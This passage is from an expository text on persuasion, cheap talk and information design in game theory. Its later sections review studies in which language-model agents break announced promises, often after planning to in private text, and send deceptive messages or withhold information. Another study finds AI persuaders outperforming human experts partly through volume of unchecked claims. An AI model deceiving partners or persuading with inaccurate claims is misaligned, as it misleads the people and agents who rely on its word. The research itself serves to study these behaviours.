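posterior(ω) ≤ prior(ω) / fit(d)

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also prove the converse. If the receiver will consider any explanation of the data, the sender can produce every set of beliefs that satisfies this limit in all states.

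The more probable an explanation makes the data, the less it can change beliefs. Suppose a broker wants a client to buy a fund that had high returns last year. The client thinks that 20 percent of funds are good, and that 75 percent of good funds and 25 percent of bad ones have high returns in a given year. He therefore gives high returns a probability of 35 percent. Seeing them raises his belief that the fund is good to 43 percent, but he buys only if that belief is at least 50 percent.

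If the broker says that only good funds ever have high returns, her explanation has a fit of 20 percent, and the client rejects it because it fits worse than his default. She can instead say that all good funds and nearly 19 percent of bad ones have high returns. This explanation fits as well as his default, at 35 percent, and raises his belief that the fund is good to 0.2/0.35, or 57 percent, so he buys. If he had initially believed that only 10 percent of funds were good, no explanation could have persuaded him to buy.

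### Convictions after either report

Suppose a laboratory issues either report A or report B, and by default the judge thinks each is equally likely whether or not the defendant is guilty. Either report then has a fit of 0.5, so the prosecutor can raise the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

If the report is A, the prosecutor tells the judge that guilty defendants always produce A and innocent ones produce it with probability 2/7. The fit is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5, which matches her default, and her belief rises to 0.6. If the report is B, he tells the same story with A and B swapped. She convicts in both cases, so the conviction rate is 100 percent, compared with 60 percent for a prosecutor who commits to a test and faces a Bayesian judge.

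The 60 percent ceiling depended on the judge's posteriors averaging to her prior of 0.3, but now they average to 0.6. Each of the prosecutor's stories is Bayes plausible on its own. Under the first, report B would prove innocence, so the average posterior would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. But the judge never concludes from B that the defendant is innocent, because the prosecutor changes his story when B arrives.

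The judge gets 0.3 from always convicting, when she could get 0.7 by ignoring the laboratory. A committed prosecutor could never lower a Bayesian judge's payoff below 0.7. Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in their *Online Appendix*, split the effect of persuasion on the receiver into two components. The information component is what she would gain by moving from her default to the truth, and the framing component is what she gains or loses by moving from the truth to the sender's explanation. Suppose the prosecutor's story about A is true. A judge who knew this would convict after A and acquit after B, for a payoff of 0.8. The information component is then 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the framing component is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5.

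More detailed evidence can make the judge easier to mislead. An explanation that leads her to convict can have a fit of at most 0.6, so the prosecutor succeeds only if her default gives the actual report a probability of 0.6 or less. If the laboratory could issue ten different reports, each with probability 0.1 under her default, he could make her certain of guilt after any of them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that more data help the persuader when the receiver is open to many interpretations of them, but limit him when she will accept only the true one.

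### Defences against a tailored story

The judge could set a higher standard for explanations from people with an interest in the verdict. In the two-report case, a prosecutor's story that leads to conviction fits at most 1.2 times as well as the judge's default, so she is safe if she requires a larger advantage. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that such scepticism tends to make receivers less responsive to all data, including data the persuader has interpreted correctly.

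Averaging the explanations, weighted by how well they fit, doesn't protect her. The prosecutor would switch to claiming that the report proves guilt. That claim has a fit of 0.3 and the default explanation has a fit of 0.5, so the claim gets a weight of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 3/8. Her belief in guilt becomes 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 0.3, or 0.56, and she still convicts after either report.

Making the prosecutor speak before the report arrives doesn't protect the judge either if he can offer more than one story. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies a sender who supplies interpretations without knowing what the receiver will observe. Suppose the prosecutor announces both his stories in advance, with the 2/7 in them increased to 0.35. After report A, the story in which A points to guilt has a fit of 0.545, the opposite story has 0.455 and the default has 0.5, so the judge adopts the first story and convicts.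 After B, she adopts the other story and also convicts.

A defence lawyer does help in this case. He can say that the laboratory would have issued the same report whoever committed the crime. This explanation has a fit of 1, the highest possible. It leaves the judge's belief at 0.3, so she acquits. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that when two lawyers compete to explain evidence that is open to any interpretation, the juror gives the verdict she would have given without the evidence. Competition therefore protects the judge from the prosecutor, but it also keeps her from learning anything from an informative report.

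Some people do allow for a speaker's motives. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) examines why a weak argument for a claim can make people less inclined to believe it. This response is reasonable if the speaker wants to persuade and would have used the strongest evidence available, because a weak argument then suggests that there was nothing better. In an experiment called the Stick Contest, a model of listeners who reason this way fitted people's judgments better than the alternatives did.

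Senders can also combine new evidence with a new explanation. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a receiver may believe that y causes x when the sender wants her to believe that x causes y. He can sometimes persuade her by revealing a third variable whose correlations with x and y fit his explanation. He can't mislead her about the direction if she can already determine it from the data she has.

### Senders who know the receiver's mistakes

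A receiver may also make mistakes that the sender can predict but can't choose. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's graphical method to a large class of such mistakes. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) describes the assumption as a systematic bias that turns the correct Bayesian posterior into the belief the receiver actually holds. The correct posteriors still average to the prior, so the sender can plot his payoff against the correct posterior, allowing for the receiver's distortion, and take the concave closure as before.

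A rule named after David Grether is a convenient example:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. Under Bayes' rule, α and β both equal 1. The judge reacts too little to evidence if β is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. The table gives the prosecutor's best test in each case, with α kept at 1.

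| Judge | Likelihood ratio needed to convict | Chance that an innocent defendant gets g | Convictions per 1,000 | Judge's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underreacts (β = 0.5) | 5.4 | 0.18 | 429 | 0.87 |
| Bayesian (β = 1) | 2.3 | 0.43 | 600 | 0.70 |
| Overreacts (β = 2) | 1.5 | 0.65 | 758 | 0.54 |

Underreaction helps the judge because the prosecutor has to order a more accurate test to persuade her. So a bias that hurts someone interpreting neutral data can help against a strategic sender. The advantage disappears if the prosecutor doesn't know about the bias and orders the test meant for a Bayesian judge, because an underreacting judge then acquits everyone. Overreaction makes the judge worse off than if she had seen no evidence.

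Researchers have used the same rule to make language models behave more like human receivers. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, to play receivers with particular values of α and β. One receiver has α = 1.029 and β = 0.304. To convict under the court case's prior, a judge with these values would need evidence about 18 times as probable from a guilty defendant as from an innocent one.

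A sender can also gain by releasing information in stages when the receiver is biased. A Bayesian reaches the same belief whether evidence arrives all at once or in parts. Suppose the judge moves only halfway from her current belief to the correct one after each report, and convicts at 0.75. A single perfect test raises her belief in a guilty defendant from 0.3 to 0.65, and she acquits. A second perfect test raises it to 0.825, and she convicts. Azrieli and Das show that staged release benefits the sender in many standard settings, although it never does with a Bayesian receiver.

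(A receiver may also update correctly but choose actions with some random error, which economists call quantal response, or learn by trial and error without forming explicit beliefs.)

### When the sender doesn't know what the receiver knows

The prosecutor's 60 percent solution leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting after a g report, so another source of information can easily undermine it. Suppose she also hears the witness from the court case, who is right 60 percent of the time. After g, the testimony moves her belief from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal probability. She convicts only in the first case, so the conviction rate falls from 60 percent to 30 percent.

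*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) gives a rule for a sender who has a best guess, or *conjecture*, about what else receivers may learn and how they will act, but fears that it is wrong. The sender first finds the policies that give him the highest payoff in the worst case, in which an adversary supplies the extra information and, when receivers are indifferent between actions, picks the one that is worst for him. Among those policies, he then chooses the one that is best under his conjecture.

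In the court case, the first step leaves only full revelation, which guarantees the prosecutor a 30 percent conviction rate because the judge has nothing further to learn. If a report instead leaves her belief in guilt at some p strictly between 0 and 1, an adversary can hold the conviction rate in those cases down to 2p − 1, or to zero if p is 0.5 or less. Both figures are below p, the conviction rate if the truth were revealed in those cases. The prosecutor therefore gives up his 60 percent conviction rate for a guaranteed 30 percent. In other problems, guarding against the worst case requires the sender to separate only some of the states, and he uses his conjecture to choose what else to reveal.

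The prosecutor may also be unsure of the judge's prior. If it is 0.25 and he orders the test designed for 0.3, a g report raises her belief in guilt to only 0.44, so she never convicts. If he knows only that her prior is at least 0.25, he can choose a test that wrongly reports g for a third of innocent defendants instead of 3/7, and she will convict after every g report. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a sender who estimates the possible priors from past actions of people with the same preferences as the receiver, then chooses the test with the best worst-case payoff.

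### Receivers who notice different features of a message

Two people can read the same message in ordinary language and notice different clues. Suppose that 10 percent of emails are fraudulent attempts to steal a password. Of these, 60 percent sound urgent and 80 percent contain a link to the wrong address, compared with 20 percent and 2 percent of genuine emails. Suppose also that the two features are independent within each group. If an email has both features, a reader who notices only the urgency puts the chance of fraud at 25 percent, while one who also notices the link puts it at 93 percent.

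*LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026) builds such differences into a signalling game. The sender chooses a *semantic control*, such as an instruction to a language model, and the model then writes a message that varies at random. The receiver scores the message using the linguistic features she notices, which depend on her type, which Zhu calls her *awareness*. He calls her consistent failure to notice the other features *systematic blindness*. She can apply a sound statistical rule to her score and still miss a deception that another reader would catch.

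Zhu looks for perfect Bayesian equilibria of this game and for ways to change them. A designer can train receivers to notice more, lower the sender's payoff from deceptive instructions, or change the mix of receivers. The aim is an equilibrium in which all senders choose harmless controls, whatever their motives. In Zhu's simulations, greater awareness and guardrails that lowered the payoff from deception both reduced successful phishing, but the simulations don't establish how much training would help real readers.

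*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), which studies messages between language models, proves that knowing the receiver's type helps a sender only if it changes which message is best. A message may be much more likely to mislead some receivers than others and still be the best choice for all of them.

### Experts against language models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of human and AI persuaders. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as receivers. In the first three, each receiver rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation and rated the proposal again. Receivers were randomly assigned to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation about something non-political. The AI models, which included Claude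 Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | Humans' effect against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their past conversations, but these debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

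In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. In a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The effects of the policy conversations also mostly faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after those conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

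The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, and its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

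A claim can persuade without informing anyone, so these results don't show that information persuaded the receivers. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between several explanations. Each claim may add some weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and receivers mostly couldn't tell them apart. Slowing and shortening the AI's messages changed the number of claims, but it also made receivers enjoy the conversations less and feel less understood.

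The average shift doesn't show that receivers broke Bayes' rule either. Bayes plausibility concerns an average over all the states the receiver thinks possible, whereas each policy question has one set of facts. If those facts favour the proposal, Bayesian receivers who learn them could move towards it on average. Agreement ratings also depend on values and aren't probabilities.

To separate the effect of information from that of presentation, an experiment would have to give every persuader the same claims and vary only the wording, order and speed. To test whether receivers update by Bayes' rule, researchers could use many factual questions with known answers, assign persuaders at random to the true or false side, and tell receivers about the random assignment. If receivers' initial probabilities are accurate on average, those who update by Bayes' rule would not, on average, move towards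 the persuader's side.

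## Announcing intentions before a game is played

The prosecutor and the other senders discussed so far knew a fact that the receiver didn't. Now suppose that all the players know the payoffs and are unsure only about what the others will do. In *pre-play communication*, one or more players say what they intend to do before anyone acts. Their messages still don't directly affect payoffs, and they don't have to do what they announced.

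Announcing intentions achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma between self-interested players who meet once. Low effort was dominant for both Susan and Roberto in their joint project, so no promise could change what either of them should do.

Adding players doesn't help. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, use a version called the diner's dilemma, in which five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8. A cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, of which she pays only 1.2. She gains 3.8 whatever the others order, so all five order the expensive dish and get 2 each. They would get 3 each if they all ordered the cheap one, but a promise to do so gives nobody a reason to keep it. (If the same people dine together every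 week, the threat of future retaliation can make promises worth keeping, as it did for the prosecutor who met the same judge repeatedly.)

Susan and Roberto's dinner is the opposite case. If they can't talk and each picks one of the three good restaurants at random, they meet one time in three and get 1 each on average. If Susan says "Eatery 2" and Roberto believes her, they get 3 each. She has no reason to mislead him, because if she were going to Eatery 1, she would want him to go there too. Talking can also get them out of a bad habit. If they always meet at the station, neither gains by going elsewhere alone, but if one suggests a better place, they can both go there. Babbling is still an equilibrium here, as it is whenever messages don't directly affect payoffs, but it's hard to see why two people who want the same thing would ignore each other.

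### Aumann's stag hunt

In many games, the players agree on the best outcome, but aiming for it is risky. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk may be worthless in such games, even when the outcome they want is an equilibrium. His example is a *stag hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both hunt it, but either can catch a hare alone. In each pair of payoffs, Susan's comes first.

| | Roberto hunts stag | Roberto hunts hare |
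|---|---|---|
| Susan hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Susan hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If Roberto thinks Susan will hunt stag with probability p, stag gives him 9p and hare gives him 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p. He should hunt stag only if

9p ≥ 7 + p, or p ≥ 7/8

Suppose Roberto isn't that confident, and Susan tells him that she will hunt stag. She wants him to believe her whether or not she means it. If she hunts stag, she gets 9 if he joins her and 0 if he doesn't. If she hunts hare, she gets 8 if he hunts stag and 7 if he doesn't. She would make the same promise in either case, so Roberto learns nothing about her plan from it, and by Bayes' rule he should be as doubtful as before.

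The argument depends on one payoff, the one from hunting hare while the other player hunts stag. Suppose it were 6 instead of 8, perhaps because the stag hunter scares off the hares. If Susan planned to hunt hare, she would then want Roberto to hunt hare too, so she wouldn't promise to hunt stag. Roberto could therefore believe her if she did promise it.

### Farrell's reply

Joseph Farrell replied that it matters whether Susan talks before or after she decides. In Aumann's version, she has already chosen the hare when she speaks. If she speaks before choosing and expects Roberto to believe her promise to hunt stag, stag will give her 9 and hare only 8, so she wants to keep her promise. Roberto can work this out, which gives him a reason to believe her.

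Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that a message about intentions may have.

- It is *self-committing* if the speaker's best action, once the listener believes the message and responds to it, is to do what she said.
- It is *self-signalling* if she wants him to believe it when it is true and doesn't want him to believe it when it is false.

"I'm off to Eatery 2" is both self-committing and self-signalling, and a promise of high effort in the prisoner's dilemma is neither. Susan's promise to hunt stag is self-committing but not self-signalling. Aumann argues that a message isn't credible unless it is self-signalling, while Farrell's reply relies on the promise being self-committing. Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force, but they suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal in coordinating on stag.

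Neither argument settles the matter, because both responses to the promise are consistent with equilibrium. Susan keeps her word if Roberto believes her, but if he doubts her, she expects him to hunt hare and hunts hare herself, so either response turns out to be right. The payoffs determine how much trust Farrell's reply requires. Suppose some speakers have already decided to hunt hare but promise stag anyway, while everyone else keeps the promise. Roberto should then hunt stag as long as no more than one speaker in eight is lying. In a stag hunt where hunting stag requires less confidence in the other hunter, he could act on the promise even with many more liars.

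### A mediator who speaks to each player in private

Talk between the players works less well when they disagree about which equilibrium is best. In *Chicken*, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Roberto swerves | Roberto goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Susan swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Susan goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. "I'm going straight" is self-committing, because a listener who believes it will swerve, and the speaker then does best by going straight. But it isn't self-signalling. If Susan has decided to swerve, she still wants Roberto to swerve, because that gives her 6 instead of 2. Both drivers therefore have a reason to say it, whatever they plan to do.

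Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other goes straight and gets 7. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, so they crash one time in nine and get 14/3 (about 4.67) each on average. A longer conversation can help them choose among these equilibria, for example by a coin toss, but both drivers hear every word, so they must still play one of the three afterwards. The two payoffs add up to at most 28/3 in each equilibrium, so no conversation can give both drivers more than 14/3 on average.

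A mediator can do better by instructing each driver privately. Suppose she picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only Susan swerves, or only Roberto swerves. She tells each driver what to do, but not what she told the other. Both know how she chooses and are free to ignore her. To check whether they would obey, we can consider each of Susan's two possible instructions, assuming that Roberto follows his.

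- If the mediator tells her to go straight, Susan knows that he will swerve. Going straight gives her 7 and swerving 6, so she obeys.
- If the mediator tells her to swerve, he is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going straight gives her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so she obeys again.

The game looks the same to Roberto, so he obeys too. Each driver gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average, and they never crash.

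A *correlated equilibrium* is a rule for recommending actions to players such that each player does best by obeying if the others obey. Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, because a mediator could recommend the actions that the players would choose anyway. The converse is false, as the average of 5 shows.

The mediator must give the instructions privately. If both drivers were told aloud to swerve, each would expect the other to swerve and would go straight. A driver told privately to swerve obeys because the other may have been told to go straight. This risk is larger than it needs to be to make her obey, so the mediator can recommend that both swerve half the time, and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. This raises the average payoff to 5.25. A driver told to swerve is now exactly indifferent between obeying and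 going straight, like the judge after a g report, so the mediator can't raise the payoff any further.

The mediator needs no information about the world, although one who knows a hidden fact can do more. The players must trust that she chooses recommendations as she said she would, so she needs commitment, like the prosecutor with a laboratory. Even with commitment, she can't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to choose high effort gains 1 by disobeying, whatever the mediator told the other player.

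### Small language models that exchange messages

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) tested whether free messages make language models' play more predictable. The study used small, openly available versions of Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing how many there would be. The prompt presented the game in one of six ways, for example as a market, a friendship or a negotiation between countries. In half the games, each agent sent the other one short sentence before every round.

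Lore and Heydari measured the stability of play by how far the average cooperation rate in each round strayed from a smooth curve. Messages brought the rates significantly closer to the curve in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and framing, and moved them significantly away in none. In further tests, however, messages sometimes made play less stable. This happened with Falcon and Gemma in the friendship framing when the models always gave their most probable reply, and with one-word messages in some networks of 50 agents. Stability in this sense does not measure cooperation, since agents who defected in every round would get a perfect score.

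Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied three games in addition to the prisoner's dilemma. Snowdrift ranks its payoffs in the same order as Chicken. The stag hunt ranks them in the same order as Aumann's but is much less risky, since hunting stag is best whenever the other player does so with probability above 1/3. In the third game, Harmony, cooperation is best whatever the other player does. The experiment covered 19,200 pairs of agents. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them.

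The two papers use the same models, framings, number of rounds and number of pairs per condition for the prisoner's dilemma. Neither states whether they share data, so it is safer not to count their results for that game as two independent confirmations.

| Game | Cooperative choices: without, with messages | Both cooperate: without, with messages | Average payoff: without, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
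| Prisoner's dilemma | 59%, 82% | 42%, 72% | 2.34, 2.74 |
| Snowdrift | 62%, 84% | 48%, 75% | 2.25, 2.81 |
| Stag hunt | 71%, 89% | 56%, 83% | 3.38, 4.37 |
| Harmony | 70%, 90% | 58%, 83% | 3.40, 4.43 |

The prompts for the stag hunt told the agents not to reveal which action they would take, so their messages were not announcements. The stag-hunt row therefore can't show whether a promise to hunt stag is credible, even though it appears to support Farrell.

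The Harmony row also suggests that something other than trust raised cooperation. Cooperation rose by about as much there as in the stag hunt, although a player in Harmony should cooperate even if she is certain the other won't. Most of the gain came from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they alternated between the two actions, and 91.5 percent of the Qwen agents switched at every opportunity. Messages largely ended the alternation. Falcon and Gemma cooperated in 87 and 91 percent of stag-hunt choices without messages, and messages changed those figures by less than two percentage points.

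In a further test, Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with unrelated text such as "The sky is blue" and recalculated how likely each model was to switch. For Falcon, the unrelated text reduced expected switching by 4.8 percentage points and the real message by 4.4. For Qwen, the real message did more, with a reduction of 12.9 points against 7.4. So the content of a message mattered for Qwen, but part of the effect came from having any text at all before the choice. (The experiment always labelled the actions A and B and listed them in that order, so the alternation may be a reluctance to repeat the last letter rather than a strategy.)

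### Models that say what they will do

Shi and colleagues had five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then took turns announcing an action, having seen the earlier announcements, and finally each chose an action in secret. Afterwards, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, none of which is still among the strongest. For groups in which all five agents used the same model, the table shows how often agents broke their announcements and, in brackets, the share of those breaches in which the private plan had already named an action different from the one announced.

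| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar: going pays 10 if fewer than half go, −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Shared lake: each agent takes up to 5 fish, but all get 0 if the total exceeds 15 | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: a volunteer gets 0; the others get 1 if anyone volunteers, −5 if nobody does | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
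| Public goods: contributions grow by half and are then shared equally | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link: three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice one's own | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Shi and colleagues conclude that when agents broke an announcement, they had usually planned to. That holds for the diner's dilemma and public goods, but GPT-5.2 is a clear exception in the volunteer's dilemma and the El Farol bar. The paper's text puts the planned share for GPT-5.2 in El Farol above 96 percent, but its tables imply 32 percent. The private plan is also text generated by the model, and it may not reflect what produced the choice.

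Agents can break their announcements without hurting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and they earned 2 each. Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 each.

Claude's behavior in the same game fits the theory well. In the first round, every agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In the second round, only 6 percent broke their announcements, because nearly all of them announced the expensive dish. The announcements became more honest, but the orders did not change, and the average payoff was about 2 in both rounds.

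The weakest-link game is the closest to a stag hunt. All five agents choosing the highest effort, 5, is an equilibrium that pays 5 each, but an agent who tries hard while another does nothing loses 10. Unlike Aumann's hare hunter, an agent who plans to do nothing gets 0 whatever the others do, so she gains nothing by making them believe a false promise. The Claude groups kept every announcement and earned the full 5 in every round. Among GPT-5.2 agents, breaches fell from 57 percent in the first round to 11 percent in the last, but the average payoff stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 because the promises they kept were for little effort.

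Announcements failed badly when somebody had to take on a role. In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, 98 of the 100 Llama agents said they would volunteer, but none did. Among Claude agents, 60 percent promised to volunteer in the first round, and again none did. Over all ten rounds, the average payoff was negative for each of the three models, while an agent who volunteered every time would have got 0. If a mediator had named one volunteer at random, each agent would have got 0.8 on average. The named agent would obey because refusing would lower her payoff by 5, and the others would obey because volunteering as well would lower theirs by 1.

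A mediator could also have sent two agents to the El Farol bar each round, for an average payoff of 4. Neither of them would want to stay home, and a third agent who joined them would lose 5. The GPT-5.2, Claude and Llama groups actually earned averages of −0.88, 0.71 and 0.01. They could have coordinated without a mediator by letting the first two agents to speak claim the places.

### Models that read announcements differently

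Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that spoke first among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 a round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, while the others averaged 2.62. These payoffs would result if the other agents always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 percent with Claude. In groups of only Claude and GPT-5.2 agents, all of them earned about 2.

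Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This fits the finding that a Llama agent did even worse when it heard everyone else's announcements before making its own, averaging 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. Two other results fit less well. In all-Llama groups, the agents ordered the cheap dish even though nearly everyone had announced the expensive one, so they weren't responding to promises of restraint. And when two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents did better, scoring 4.38 against 1.53. A cleaner test would hold past play fixed and change only what the other agents announce.

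A large gap in payoffs can also arise without one model exploiting another. The biggest gap in the experiment was in the El Farol game, where a single Claude agent that spoke last averaged 8.55 and the four Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Claude agent went to an empty bar because the Llama agents nearly always stayed home. Llama agents did the same when they played only with each other, and earned about as much.

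### Whether the test produces the deception

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models in one-shot games and found that the models broke public promises in about 56.6 percent of scenarios. Most of the models showed no sign in their text of knowing that they were breaking a promise. One possible reason is that the experimenters had assigned the promises, so the models had not chosen to make them.

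The agents in *When Agents Lie* wrote their own announcements, but the procedure may also encourage deception. Each agent is told to maximise its outcome, then answers separate private questions about what it will do and what it will say. Every agent must then name an action in public, so one that would rather not disclose its plan can only reveal it or misstate it.

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed these features. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where the agents gathered resources and could write whatever they liked or nothing at all. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. Deceptive messages still made up 28.65 percent of the total when the agents' goals were fully aligned, 21.65 percent when they competed and 19.31 percent when goals were mixed.

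The high rate among aligned agents is odd, because players who want the same thing have nothing to gain by misleading each other. Rounds with unplanned deception outnumbered rounds with planned deception by about four to one in these groups, so many of the false messages may have come from changed plans or mistakes. Among competing agents the ratio was reversed, but in 61 to 93 percent of the rounds classed as planned deception, depending on the group, the agents sent no deceptive messages and withheld information instead. A count of false statements or broken promises would miss this.

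The result is good evidence that when a test forces agents to speak, planned deception will appear as lies, even though the same model might have kept quiet if allowed to. The new experiment doesn't show how much of the deception in the earlier games came from forcing agents to speak, because it changed the game, the model and the prompts as well as allowing silence.

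## Persuading several receivers whose payoffs depend on each other

*Information design* covers senders who can reveal hidden facts and can also tell each player something different. The sender commits to a rule that gives each player a message depending on the state, and the players then play a game with each other. The mediator in Chicken could send the drivers different messages but knew nothing about the world that they didn't, while the prosecutor with a laboratory had only one judge to persuade.

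### Obedience for every player

As in the court case, the sender loses nothing by merging messages that lead a player to the same action, as long as the players play the equilibrium the sender prefers. The sender therefore needs to consider only rules that privately recommend an action to each player. Bergemann and Morris call such a rule a *Bayes correlated equilibrium* if every player finds it best to obey when the others obey.

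Let ψ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, and let σ(a | θ) be the probability that the rule recommends the list of actions a in that state. Write aᵢ for player i's own action, a₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for her payoff. Obedience requires that

Σ ψ(θ) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every action aᵢ that the rule might recommend to her and every alternative a′ᵢ. The sum runs over all states and all actions of the other players. The square bracket is her gain from obeying in one particular case, and the terms in front of it give the probability of that case.

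A player who has heard a recommendation would use posterior probabilities here, which means dividing each term by the overall probability of hearing it. But the divisor is the same in every term, so it doesn't affect the sign of the sum and we can leave it out. The inequality is then linear in the probabilities σ. The sender's own expected payoff is linear in them too, so finding the best rule is a *linear program*, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. With two players, two actions and two states, there are eight probabilities to choose and four obedience inequalities to satisfy. (The number of probabilities grows quickly as players are added.)

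With a single player, this is the prosecutor's problem. With a single state, it is the mediator's, and the solutions are correlated equilibria.

Bergemann and Morris also apply the definition to situations where nobody designs the information. The Bayes correlated equilibria of a game are the outcomes that could arise under some information structure, so a researcher can test a theory of behaviour without knowing what the players knew. In the court case, obedience requires 0.3 times the conviction rate for guilty defendants to be at least 0.7 times the rate for innocent ones. If a judge with those payoffs convicted half of the innocent, her behaviour would be inconsistent with Bayes' rule whatever evidence she had seen.

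### Two firms and a government

In Bergemann and Morris's main example, a government wants two firms to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability. A firm gets 0 if it stays out and the following payoffs if it invests:

| | The other firm invests | The other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | x + e | x |
| Bad state | −1 + e | −1 |

When e is positive, each firm gains more from investing if the other does too, so their investments are *strategic complements*. When e is negative, the investments are *strategic substitutes*. The government cares only about how often each firm invests.

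Let x be 0.5. Without information, neither firm invests. If e is 0, the firms don't affect each other and each is in the judge's position. The government then always recommends investment in the good state and recommends it half the time in the bad state.

When e is not 0 but is small, it is still best to recommend investment to both firms in the good state. Let p be the probability that a given firm gets this recommendation in the bad state, and r the probability that both firms do. A firm obeys if

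½(x + e) − ½p + ½re ≥ 0, or p ≤ x + e + re

The government wants p to be as large as possible. With complements, a larger r relaxes the limit, so the government always sends both firms the same message and r equals p. With substitutes, a larger r tightens the limit, so in the bad state the government avoids telling both firms to invest. The table gives the highest possible p for three ways of sending the messages.

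| Messages in the bad state | Complements (e = 0.1) | Substitutes (e = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same message to both firms | 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 | 0.4/1.1 = 0.36 |
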